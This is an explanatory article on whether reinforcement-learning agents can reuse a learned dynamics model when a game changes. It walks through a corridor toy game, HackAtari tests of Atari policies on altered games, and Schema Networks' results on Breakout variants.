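# Reusing a learned dynamics model when a game changes, without retraining a policy

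## What an agent learns about a game, and what can change in it

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying things and collecting rewards. Researchers have tested agents on games for decades because a game provides a screen to read, buttons to press and a score. Most agents that play well have learned which button to press in each situation. An agent can also learn how the game works, meaning what will happen next if it presses a given button. Both kinds of knowledge lead to much the same play until someone changes the game. An agent that has learned only what to do may then have habits that no longer fit, while one that has learned how the game works could, in principle, use the same knowledge to compute a new plan and play the new version well at the first attempt. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017)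 reported this for altered versions of the Atari game Breakout, with "no need for policy adaptation". How far the result extends depends on exactly what the agent learned and what changed in the game.

### The Markov decision process

Researchers describe a game as a Markov decision process, a list of five items written (S, A, T, R, γ). A toy game set in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7, illustrates all five. The agent starts in cell 4, and reaching the exit in cell 7 earns 1 point and ends the game.

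- S is the set of states, the situations the game can be in. Here a state is just the cell the agent occupies.
- A is the set of actions: the left key and the right key.
- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Pressing right in cell 4 leads to cell 5 with probability 1, and pressing left in cell 1 leaves the agent in cell 1.
- R is the reward function: 1 for the move into cell 7, and 0 for every other move.
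- γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full, on the second move 0.9, on the third 0.81.

Three presses of the right key therefore earn the agent 0.81, and no other way of playing earns more. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A single frame of Breakout is not enough to serve as the state, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

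The starting state and the observation function also matter when games change. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) includes the starting state in its definition as a probability distribution. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the observation function, which turns the state into what the agent receives, usually a picture.

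### Policies, value functions and dynamics models

A policy is a learned rule that maps each situation directly to an action. The best policy for the corridor is "go right" in every cell.

A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward an agent can get from a state. A common form, written Q(s, a), scores each action in each state, assuming the agent plays well afterwards. In the corridor, pressing right is worth 1 in cell 6, 0.9 in cell 5 and 0.81 in cell 4. Pressing left in cell 4 is worth 0.66, because the agent then has to walk back. The agent chooses the action with the higher score. An agent is model-free if it learns a policy or a value function but not how actions change the state.

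A dynamics model is a learned stand-in for T: a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The simplest version, as Moerland and colleagues set it out, is a table of counts. If n(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s led to s′, then

T(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) ÷ (all the times the agent took a in s).

Modern systems replace the table with a neural network, usually adding an image encoder in front and a reward predictor (a learned stand-in for R) alongside. Together these form a world model. Moerland and colleagues identify reversibility as the useful property of any such model. In the real game, the agent must continue from wherever its last move took it, but with a model it can make repeated queries about the same state, in any order.

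The old goal sits inside a policy and a value function in a way one can read off an equation. The best action values satisfy

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Both T and R appear on the right, and so does Q itself, so a change in the reward at one spot passes back through the chain to states far away from it. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, turned this into a test. Their environments have two exits. One pays 4 and the other 2, until the experimenters cut the first payment to 1. Nothing else changes, yet the best action flips in almost every state. A policy is the end product of this calculation with T and R no longer separable, and so it offers no place to swap in a new reward.

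The case for reusing dynamics models is that the counting formula contains no reward. But reuse also depends on the data, which the agent collected while pursuing the old goal. An agent that soon settled on "go right" will have spent little time in cells 1 to 3, so its table may have no entries there. The benchmark *AnyGoal* (2026) examines this problem by running one trained world model on both its original task and goal-shifted variants, and scoring its predictions and the plans built on them.

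The old goal can also affect a model that predicts several steps ahead from a single action, because, as Wan and colleagues point out, its predictions depend on the policy that chose the later actions. Suppose a model predicts where the agent will be two moves after pressing left in cell 4, and the training data came from an agent that otherwise went right. The model predicts cell 4, so going left appears to achieve nothing. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) describes the internal representations of neural world models as generally tied to the training task too. It proposes making the reward prediction depend only on a few structured, symbolic parts of the state, so that somebody can write a new reward over those parts and the model can use it without further play.

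### Planning during play, retraining and zero-shot transfer

An agent can turn a dynamics model's predictions into actions by planning during play. At each move, a planner starts from the current state, tries out sequences of actions in the model, and adds up the predicted rewards for each. The agent makes the first move of the best sequence, discards the rest, and plans again from the state it reaches. Each trial sequence is a rollout, in which the planner feeds every predicted state back into the model to get the next one. In the corridor, a planner that looks three moves ahead compares 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences, and only right-right-right scores anything. Moerland and colleagues call this arrangement "planning over a learned model" and distinguish it from model-based reinforcement learning proper, in which the agent also stores a policy or value function for the whole game.

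Alternatively, the agent can retrain by playing the changed game, often for a very long time, and adjusting the parameters of its policy or value function until they fit. Training in imagination lies between the two approaches, because the agent still has to learn a policy but learns it from a world model's rollouts instead of the real game.

Zero-shot transfer is an agent's performance on a game variant before any learning on it. Kirk and colleagues rule out extra training on the variant and any data from it, but their formal definition lets a policy with memory adapt within a single episode. A planner qualifies because it reads the variant's current state, as any player must, and updates no parameters.

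### Four kinds of change

Kirk and colleagues sort the differences between versions of a game by which part of the decision process varies. Changes to the state are layout changes (where objects are and how many there are), changes to the dynamics are rule changes (how states follow from actions), changes to the observations are appearance changes (how the game looks), and changes to the reward are goal changes (what the game rewards). *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same four categories and illustrates each in a small grid world. The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom (layout), obstacles that stood still begin to move one cell per step (rules), the reward for reaching the target falls from 10 to 1 (goal), and the agent's view of the grid shifts by one cell (appearance). Its layout category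 is narrower than Kirk and colleagues', since the target and obstacles stay in place.

A frozen component is one whose parameters no longer update. What stays valid after each change looks like this:

| Change | Part of the process affected | Frozen policy | Frozen dynamics model | Frozen reward predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Starting state | Often wrong | Valid if it learned rules about objects and not facts about places | Valid on the same condition |
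| Goal | R | Wrong wherever the best action differs | Valid, where the old data reach | Wrong |
| Rule | T | Often wrong | Wrong wherever the rule applies | Valid if the same outcomes still pay |
| Appearance | Observation function | At risk if it reads the screen | Rules still true, but the encoder may misread the state | At risk for the same reason |

Changes in the appearance row cause more trouble in practice than in theory. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a testing platform, found that planning success dropped sharply for most world models under even mild visual changes. How well a model copes seems to depend a good deal on its encoder. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), models that planned over features from a large pretrained vision network held up fairly well when objects changed their look, while performance collapsed for a model that had learned its own features from scratch.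 Every model in that comparison failed when an object's shape changed, which is also a rule change because it alters how things collide.

The evidence is also uneven across the rows. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in 2021, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. None varied the reward alone, and only one varied the dynamics alone. Tests designed for each of these two changes have since appeared. *AnyGoal* covers new goals, and *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies games in which gravity or friction varies while the reward function stays fixed.

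### The corridor, changed four times

Each edit below starts from the original corridor. For each one, we compare a memorised "go right" policy with a planner that uses the learned move rules.

If the prize moves to cell 1, the policy still goes to cell 7, now an ordinary dead end, and keeps pressing right against the end wall. The movement rules haven't changed, so the planner can find left-left-left, worth 0.81, without learning anything new, but only if it has the new reward. With the old reward predictor, it would also head for cell 7. Either someone has to supply the new goal, or the predictor must have learned to associate the reward with touching the prize rather than with reaching cell 7. If the predictor has learned this, moving the prize counts as a layout change, because the prize is an object in the state whose position has changed. Whether an edit changes the layout or the goal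 therefore depends on how the agent describes the game.

A wall in cell 6 blocks the only exit and leaves nothing to plan for, so this example assumes that cell 1 had always held a smaller prize, worth 0.5. Before the wall was added, "go right" was still the best policy from every cell, even cell 2, where the distant exit was worth 0.66. With the wall in place, the policy walks to cell 5 and keeps trying to move right. A planner whose model includes the rule "a move into something solid fails" turns left at once and collects the smaller prize, worth 0.405 after discounting. It can have that rule only if training included something solid to bump into. A planner whose model is a table of cells does no better than the policy. The table still gives cell 6 as the result of pressing right in cell 5, so the planner keeps repeating the blocked move.

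If the keys are reversed, the policy still presses right and drifts to cell 1. The planner does the same because its model is now wrong in every cell. It predicts cell 5, the agent lands in cell 3, and the new plan from there is four more presses of the same wrong key. Here a model gives no advantage unless it can change. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) notes that world models typically stay frozen after training. Its method updates the model on each observed transition and then replans, a form of test-time training. The reward predictor doesn't need updating because cell 7 still gives the reward. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) takes advantage of this by updating only the dynamics predictor and keeping the encoder and reward predictor fixed.

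When the cells are recoloured, the memorised policy does better than the planner. "Go right" doesn't depend on the screen, so it still earns 0.81, although a policy learned from pixels would not have this protection. The planner's move rules still hold, but it has to work out from the picture which cell the agent is in and which cells give reward. Suppose the exit used to be green, the reward predictor learned that green gives reward, and cell 3 is now green. The predicted reward for one step left is then 1, which is higher than 0.81, so the planner goes left and gets no reward.

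### Two questions

In all these cases, success depends on whether the old model is still accurate for the variant and, separately, whether the agent can use that model to produce new behaviour without learning a policy. Reversing the keys makes the old model wrong. Moving the prize leaves it accurate, so the result depends on the planner. A planner that looks only two moves ahead from cell 4 scores all four of its sequences at zero, so its scores don't favour left, however accurate its model is.

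The same separation appears in full-size systems. In the *stable-worldmodel* tests, prediction error correlated poorly with planning success, and the errors in successful and failed attempts largely overlapped. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that a planner that scores predicted states by their distance from the goal can freeze in place even when every prediction is perfect. On its test tasks, the unchanged models and planners reached goals they had otherwise missed when given a nearby target from recorded experience.

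## What happens to a trained policy when an Atari game is altered

The case for reusing a dynamics model rests partly on the claim that a trained policy does badly once the game changes. Researchers have tested this claim mostly on Atari 2600 games run in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that lets a program see the screen and press the buttons. Much of the recent evidence comes from one group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. On variants that most people found easier than the original, the group's agents often fell from expert play to the level of random button presses.

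### Editing a game through the console's memory

The code of the Atari games is proprietary, so experimenters can't simply rewrite a rule. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the console's working memory (RAM) while the game runs. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 to each turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the opponent's paddle height, but the game overwrites cell 50 at every step, so the edit has to go into cell 21.

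In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the tool compares the ball's position with its previous one at each step. If the ball is heading for the agent, the tool writes the opponent's old height back into memory, so the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball. A Freeway variant stops all the cars and moves some of them to fixed positions. A Space Invaders variant shifts the player's protective shields to the right by one or three pixels, which people often fail to notice. Other edits change the reward or happen only once, when the game resets, such as a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man. By 2025 the collection held more than 224 variants of over 33 games.

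### Six agents and 128 people

A lower score on a harder game reveals little about what an agent has learned, so in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) chose mostly simplified variants and checked with human players that these were no harder than the originals. They tested six agents that learn from pixels. Four of them (DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN) learn value functions, while PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly. Each agent trained for 200 million frames on the original games, then played 17 games and 32 variants of them, 30 episodes each, with no further learning.

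They measured the change in score after subtracting what a random player gets:

change = [ (variant score − random score on variant) − (original score − random score on original) ] ÷ |original score − random score on original|

A result of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent does no better than random on the variant. Subtracting a random player's score matters because some edits change the scoring. In Asterix, swapping the hero for Obelix raises a random player's score from 219 to 2,063. PPO scores 18 on the original Pong and −15 on the lazy-enemy variant. A random player gets −20.6 on both, so the change is (5.6 − 38.6) ÷ 38.6, or about −85%.

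For the human comparison, each participant played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 with their scores recorded, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. Blüml and colleagues report both 128 and 134 participants. They explain in the appendix that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions for stopping play, skipping a phase or reporting technical trouble. They don't explain the 134, so 128 is the more reliable figure.

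People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the edit adds two police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Asterix, Freeway, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The loss in Bowling looks like an artefact. IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62, and the result counts as a loss only because the random player's score rose more.

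The human results support the claim that the variants are not harder, but they are weaker evidence about how well people transfer at the first attempt. Everyone played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and had 15 minutes to learn it. The players were also beginners with plenty of room to improve, averaging about 8 points in Breakout, where PPO averaged 391.

### The Pong shortcut

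In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the two are nearly always at the same height. A policy can therefore return almost every shot by using the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes a PPO agent that had reached the maximum score. When the opponent was hidden but the ball was still visible, the agent moved down and missed the ball.

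Maps of which pixels influenced the agent's choice had not revealed this habit, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that was tracking the ball. The lazy enemy exposes the habit because the enemy's paddle stops carrying information about the ball exactly when the agent needs it.

A learned dynamics model can pick up the same correlation. Dillies and colleagues fitted equations to about 8,000 steps of a person playing Pong, and one equation set the opponent's speed equal to the ball's speed. The true rule is more complicated, and the fitting procedure favours simple equations. They didn't test the model on any variants, but with a lazy enemy that equation would be false whenever the ball was approaching the agent.

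### Sorting the variants by kind of change

The table sorts eight of the variants into layout, goal, rule and appearance changes. The scores are from Blüml and colleagues, with the original game's score before the arrow and the variant's after it.

| Variant | Kind of change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | Rule | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | Rule, and layout for the cars moved | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
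| River Raid, firing only in critical situations | Rule | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | Layout (fewer objects), and rule (none appear) | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders, shields shifted three pixels | Layout | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | Layout | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
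| River Raid, shooting a fuel depot costs 80 points instead of earning 20 | Goal | 16,186 → 7,972 | 17,421 → 6,756 | not tested |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | Appearance | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |

The fuel-depot row should be read differently from the others, because the change itself makes a policy that plays exactly as before lose points. The lower score there shows that the policy failed to adjust, not that its play broke down.

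Several of these games are simpler than the original but still have different dynamics. Stopping the cars makes Freeway trivial for a person, but it changes the transition function, so a frozen dynamics model may be wrong there too. Whether it is wrong depends on how it predicts the cars' movement. The Freeway model that Dillies and colleagues extracted moves each car on its own fixed schedule. Cars 5 and 6 move at every step, car 8 every third frame and car 9 every fourth. This model would keep predicting moving traffic after the cars had stopped, and a planner using it might repeatedly send the chicken into the same parked car because the model predicts that the car is about to move away. A model that estimated each car's speed from the last two frames and assumed it would stay the same would predict the parked cars correctly without retraining.

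The lazy enemy should do less harm. A model that predicts that the opponent will follow the ball will misplace the opponent's paddle, but its rules for the ball still hold, and those are what a planner needs to return a shot. The firing restriction in River Raid is worse, because the model would predict a missile in many situations where pressing the fire button now does nothing.

### Lists of objects instead of pixels

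Some agents receive a description of the objects on screen instead of the raw picture, which largely protects them from changes in appearance. One PPO agent in the 2025 study saw only binary masks, which show where objects are but not their colours. It scored 259 in ordinary Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball, a change that cut the pixel-based PPO's score from 391 to 4. It also coped fairly well with the lazy enemy, going from 19 to 12. But it fell from 33 to 0 in Freeway with stopped cars, and from 8,425 to 0 in Kangaroo without enemies. SCoBots, which choose actions using decision trees over object properties, were the most robust agents in the comparison and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. All the object-based agents still had large losses on most gameplay changes.

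A policy's robustness also depends a good deal on how the object list expresses position. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of one neural network on 13 Atari games. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received its position relative to the player, so an object five pixels to the player's right is described the same way anywhere on the screen. On HackAtari variants, the version with screen positions lost 30% of its score and the version with relative positions lost 4%. They measure losses against the lowest possible score rather than a random player's score, so the 4% isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures. Neither network learned a dynamics model, so a policy with a better description of the scene seems able to gain some of the robustness expected from model reuse, at least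 for layout changes.

### Retraining, and Atari's own game modes

Retraining on the variant usually works, so the same kind of agent can play most of the variants. In the 2024 HackAtari experiments, PPO trained on ordinary Pong scored −12.6 against the lazy enemy, and PPO trained against the lazy enemy scored 18.1. But PPO scored 0 on Kangaroo without enemies even after training on it, because it never came across a reward to learn from. The few people tested on it averaged 12,200.

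Before HackAtari, researchers used variants built into the original games. Many cartridges included several versions of a game, which players chose with the console's difficulty and game-select switches, and a later version of the Arcade Learning Environment emulates those switches. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling argued in 2018 that a DQN agent could transfer to these variants, either directly or with some extra training, if its original training included suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising).

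Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering*, then covered every mode of three games: 32 versions of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. They trained Rainbow-IQN, an agent that learns a value function, on each default game for 200 million steps. They ran it unchanged on the other versions and compared it with agents trained on those versions from scratch. The transferred agent scored lower in most cases, though the results varied widely. It scored higher on some "Timed Breakout" versions, which have the same transition dynamics as ordinary Breakout and show a clock in place of the score.

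After 10 million steps of fine-tuning, meaning continued training on the new version, the default agents usually beat both the unchanged agents and agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps. Ten million steps is still far more play than the 15 minutes people had on a HackAtari variant. Because the designers meant most of these modes to be harder, we also can't tell from the scores whether a policy relied on a shortcut or just faced a harder game.

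### No dynamics model in the line-up

None of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested learned a dynamics model. They mention Dreamer, which trains its policy in imagination, but did not run it. Their study shows that policies fail on altered games, but not that an agent with a model would succeed. The stopped cars are one reason to doubt that it always would.

Literature searches up to December 2026 found no test of a model-based agent on HackAtari. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a newer platform from the same group, rebuilds more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that experimenters can edit the rules directly. Memory edits can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because the game doesn't keep their positions in RAM. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again scored lower on most modified versions, including simplified ones. The experiments used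 only PPO, and the paper leaves planning and world models to future work.

The closest test of model-based agents uses the original games rather than altered ones. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) freezes the world models of five agents that learned their policies in imagination and evaluates the models separately from the policies. In Pong, the models were clearly weaker than the agents trained on them, and this gap was widespread across a benchmark of 26 Atari games. An agent can therefore score well on the original game even when its dynamics model is too poor to plan with.

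## Schema Networks on Breakout variants

A Schema Network agent has no policy. It learns how Breakout works and what earns points, then uses that knowledge to plan every move, so it needs no retraining when the game changes as long as that knowledge still holds. Kansky and colleagues built it at the AI company Vicarious and in 2017 compared it with the model-free agents of the time on altered versions of Breakout. The system is old and its games were simple, but its rules are short enough to write out by hand, so a reader can follow a reused model from the raw data to a move.

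### Entities, attributes and schemas

A Schema Network describes the state as a list of entities, which can be anything a vision system can track, such as an object, its boundary or its surface. All entities have the same set of attributes, and each attribute is a binary variable that is 1 if the entity has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Each possible position therefore gets its own variable. This representation builds on object-oriented Markov decision processes, a 2008 formalism that also describes a game through objects and their properties.

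In the Breakout experiments, each pixel of each object was an entity with a position and 53 other attributes: 21 for the parts of a brick, 30 for the parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. Each entity had exactly one of the 53 set to 1. The paddle presumably needs so many because the ball's rebound angle depends on where it hits the paddle, as in the Atari original.

A schema is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold now, this attribute will be 1 in the next frame". A grounded schema is such a rule about particular entities at a particular time:

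φ = AND(α₁, α₂, …, α_H, a)

Each α is an attribute of some entity in the current frame, called a precondition by Kansky and colleagues, and a is an optional action. An ungrounded schema is a template for the same rule, with relative positions in place of particular entities, such as "a paddle pixel moves one cell left if the player presses left and the cell to its left is empty". The network copies this template onto every paddle pixel, at every place and time step, to produce the grounded schemas.

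Several schemas can predict the same attribute, and any one of them is enough. If v₁ to vₙ are binary variables, the two ways of combining them are

AND(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ = 1) × … × P(vₙ = 1)

OR(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − P(v₁ = 1)) × … × (1 − P(vₙ = 1)).

When every probability is 0 or 1, these are ordinary logical operations. For instance, with one active and one inactive schema, OR gives 1 − (0 × 1) = 1.

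The model also has to account for things that stay where they are. For each position attribute s of each entity it adds a self-transition, written Λ (lambda):

Λ = AND(¬φ₁, …, ¬φ_k, s)

Here φ₁ to φ_k are the schemas that would move the entity away from that position, and ¬ means "not". Suppose a paddle pixel is in column 8. If the player presses nothing, none of these schemas is active, so Λ is 1 and the pixel stays. If the player presses left and column 7 is empty, the schema from the example above is active, so Λ becomes 0 and the pixel leaves column 8.

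An attribute is 1 in the next frame if some schema predicts it or its self-transition holds. The full transition function multiplies these terms over every entity i and attribute j:

T(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ OR(φ₁, …, φ_Q, Λᵢⱼ),

where φ₁ to φ_Q are now all the grounded schemas that predict attribute j of entity i. Rewards are binary variables too, and they have schemas of their own.

### Learning a schema from frames

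Learning is a yes-or-no prediction problem. For each entity at each time step, a row x of 0s and 1s records the attributes of that entity and of its neighbours within a fixed radius, along with the action. The target y is the value of one attribute, or of a reward, one step later.

A schema is then a column w with a 1 for every input that it requires. The product (1 − x)·w counts the required inputs that are missing from the row, and the schema is active if the count is zero. A matrix W holds all the schemas for one target, and the prediction f_W(x) is 1 if any of them is active. The best W would minimise

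(1/D) × |y − f_W(X)|₁ + C × |W|₁,

where X is the table of all D rows. The first term is the share of wrong predictions. The second counts the 1s in W, so it penalises complicated rules, and C sets how heavily.

Finding the exact minimum is out of reach for anything but tiny games, so Kansky and colleagues add schemas one at a time. Each new schema must have perfect precision, meaning that it never predicts a 1 where the data show a 0, and it must explain some 1s that the earlier schemas missed. The search uses linear programs, optimisation problems with linear costs and constraints that a computer can solve quickly:

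1. Choose a row with y = 1 that no schema explains yet. Find the w, with entries between 0 and 1, that has the fewest missing inputs summed over all the rows where y = 1. It must have none missing in the chosen row and at least one missing in every row where y = 0.
2. Collect all the rows that this w explains. Find the w with the fewest requirements that still explains them and still raises no false alarms.
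3. If any entry of w is not exactly 0 or 1, repeat step 2 as a binary problem over the non-zero entries. Kansky and colleagues rarely needed this step.

The paper gives the condition for the y = 0 rows as "> 1", which would require at least two missing inputs. One missing input already makes an AND false, so the condition should presumably be "at least 1".

In this made-up example, the learner has four frames and four possible inputs, and it tries to predict a reward of +1 in the next frame. "Ball moving up" counts as a single input, although a real system would have to compare two frames to detect it.

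| Frame | Ball moving up | Brick directly above ball | Wall to the ball's left | Right key pressed | Reward next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Say the learner starts from frame A. The schema has to be active there, so it can't require a wall. It has to be inactive in frame C, where the brick is the only thing missing, so it must require the brick. Frame D has the brick and still gave no reward, so the schema must also require either upward motion or the right key. Both would fit A, C and D. Frame B decides it, because a reward arrived there without the right key, and a schema that required the key would have one input missing. The cheapest solution is therefore

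reward = AND(ball moving up, brick directly above ball),

which explains A and B, so the learner is finished with this target. The schema mentions no column of the screen and no particular brick, and so it applies to any arrangement of bricks.

Without frame B, the learner could just as well have concluded that pressing right makes bricks give a reward. Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020) wrote their own version of the system in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and found this kind of error, with some learned schemas depending on actions where the game had no such dependence. More varied data would remove these schemas. The original agent collects data by planning with its current schemas and occasionally acting at random.

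### Planning backward from a reward

A Schema Network plans by finding key presses and values for all the other variables over the next T frames that together obey every schema and include a reward of 1. Kansky and colleagues treat this as maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, the search for the most probable set of values for all the variables together. They approximate it with max-product belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables in the network repeatedly exchange messages about which values are possible.

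The toy game continues with a one-pixel-wide paddle in column 8 at height 0. The ball is in column 6 at height 4 and falls one cell per frame. A brick is in column 6 at height 6. A falling ball directly above the paddle turns upward and is one cell higher in the next frame.

The planner first runs forward from the present and marks everything that could become 1 under some choice of keys. By frame 3 the ball is at height 1, and the paddle could be in any column from 5 to 11. If the paddle is in column 6, the ball rises and is just below the brick in frame 7, so a reward is possible in frame 8. The forward pass can mark impossible outcomes as reachable because it doesn't record that the paddle can be in only one of those seven columns at a time. For example, it would mark a reward as reachable even if that reward required the paddle to be in columns 5 and 11 at once.

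The planner then picks the soonest reward that looks reachable, fixes its value at 1 and works backward. The reward in frame 8 requires the ball to be moving up under the brick in frame 7. For that, the ball must have turned in frame 3, which requires the paddle to be in column 6 then. The paddle starts in column 8, so two of the first three presses must be left. The sequence left, left, stay works, and the agent's actions after frame 3 don't affect this reward. When one chain of causes fails, a depth-first search tries another schema that predicts the same variable. When every chain fails, the planner moves on to the next reward.

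The planner then handles negative rewards, such as the penalty for losing the ball. It keeps the chosen reward fixed and sets as many penalties to 0 as one consistent plan allows. If the window contains no positive reward, the planner works backward from the earliest predicted penalty. With a window of seven frames, the brick in the toy game would be too far off, and the planner would move the paddle only to save the ball. The window also replaces the discount, since all rewards inside it count equally and those outside it are ignored. After carrying out the plan, the agent plans again.

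The planner can work backward because the model lists the causes of each event separately. For any variable, it can look up the schemas that could make it 1 and the conditions each one requires. A neural network that outputs the whole next frame has no such list, so an agent using one usually searches forward. In the toy game, with three possible moves per frame, a forward search over eight frames has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences, almost all of which earn no reward.

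### Scores on five variants

The main comparison agent was A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), a model-free agent that learns from many copies of a game at once. Kansky and colleagues trained it on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout. They trained the Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of Mini Breakout, so for them even the standard game was new. The variants changed the following:

- Offset paddle: the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
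- Middle wall: a wall in the middle of the screen blocks direct shots, so the agent has to aim around it.
- Random target: a block of bricks disappears when the ball hits it and reappears somewhere else.
- Juggling: there are three balls and no bricks.
- Half negative bricks: all the bricks that cost a point are on one side.

Both agents played these four layouts and the juggling game without retraining. The table gives the average score per episode and its spread. The second A3C column shows a version that took both the image and the objects as input.

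| Variant | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |
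| Half negative bricks | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 1.55 ± 6.41 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

The best possible score in Juggling is zero, according to *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, Vicarious' guide to the released games, so a score of −0.11 is nearly perfect. Kansky and colleagues single out this variant as hard because the agent has to work out which ball will reach the bottom first.

With the paddle raised or the wall in place, Schema Networks scored about as well as on the standard game. A3C's results are harder to interpret because its score on the standard game is missing, so we can't tell how much its performance dropped. Its scores also varied widely, with an average of 0.60 and a spread of 20 on the raised paddle.

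A separate experiment on the middle wall allowed retraining and compared Schema Networks with Progressive Networks. Progressive Networks extend A3C for transfer by freezing the network trained on the first game, adding a new network for the second, and connecting the two so that the new network can use the old one's features. Both systems trained on 100,000 frames without the wall and then 45,000 with it. The Progressive Network needed much of the second stage to reach a good score. The Schema Network scored well from the start and learned nothing more, because it already had every schema it needed. The size of a Progressive Network also grows quadratically with the number of games.

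### The half-negative-bricks test

This test examines whether an agent has learned what causes a reward. In training, bricks of six colours added a point and bricks of two colours subtracted one, with the negative bricks in random positions. In the test, one half of the wall held only positive bricks and the other half only negative ones. An agent that had connected reward with colour would aim for the positive half.

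Here both agents trained on 200,000 frames of the random arrangement, and test episodes lasted 1,000 frames instead of 2,500. Schema Networks scored higher than A3C with objects (5.77 against 1.55), but the gap is smaller than the spread in either agent's scores.

The draft that Kansky and colleagues sent for review gives different numbers. In the draft, A3C with the picture alone scored 5.95 ± 5.53, about level with the Schema Networks' 6.34 ± 4.53, and A3C with objects scored −1.75 ± 6.93. The order of the two A3C agents is reversed in the published version. Kansky and colleagues don't explain why, and the Schema Networks had trained on half as many frames in the draft. A3C may vary a lot between training runs. The Schema Networks had a positive average both times, which fits the claim that they aim at the good bricks, but the test doesn't show that A3C can't do the same.

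### Same rules, by design

Kansky and colleagues chose variants that "all share similar dynamics, but the layouts change", and they argue that an agent with the right model could in theory play any of them perfectly. A frozen dynamics model should stay valid under these layout changes if it has learned rules about objects. The results confirm that the schemas were rules of that kind, but the experiments don't test what happens when the game's rules change.

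The draft mentions a variant with moving obstacles that "required additional training to adapt to the new dynamics". The published paper leaves out both the sentence and the variant, although Vicarious released that game with the others.

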